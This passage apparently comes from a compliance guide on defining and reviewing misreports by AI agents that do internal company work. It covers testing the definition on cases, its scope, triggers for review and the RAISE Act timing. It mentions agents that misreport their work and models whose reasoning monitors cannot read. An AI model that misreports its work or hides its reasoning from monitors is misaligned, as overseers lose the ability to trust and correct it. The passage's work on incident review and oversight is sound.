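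If the three people disagree about a case, they should change the wording or record a ruling, then try the definition on cases they have not seen. If the company turns the definition into software, the lawyer should run these cases through the finished program. Half of the law students in Escher and colleagues' experiment never did this.

The document should also name the setting, which here is company staff reviewing agents that do ordinary internal work. The sales department could not cite a low number of misreports to assure customers that a chatbot is honest, because the definition doesn't cover lies told to customers.

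Finally, the company should decide which events will trigger a review and who will carry it out. An amendment to the act, or official guidance on it, would be a reason to recheck the list of conditions, and frequent disagreement between reviewers would be a reason to revisit the wording. A new model whose reasoning the monitors can't read would require new borderline cases. If the company also operates in New York, its first review should come before 1 January 2027, when the RAISE Act's 72-hour deadline will give its lawyers much less time to check each incident.
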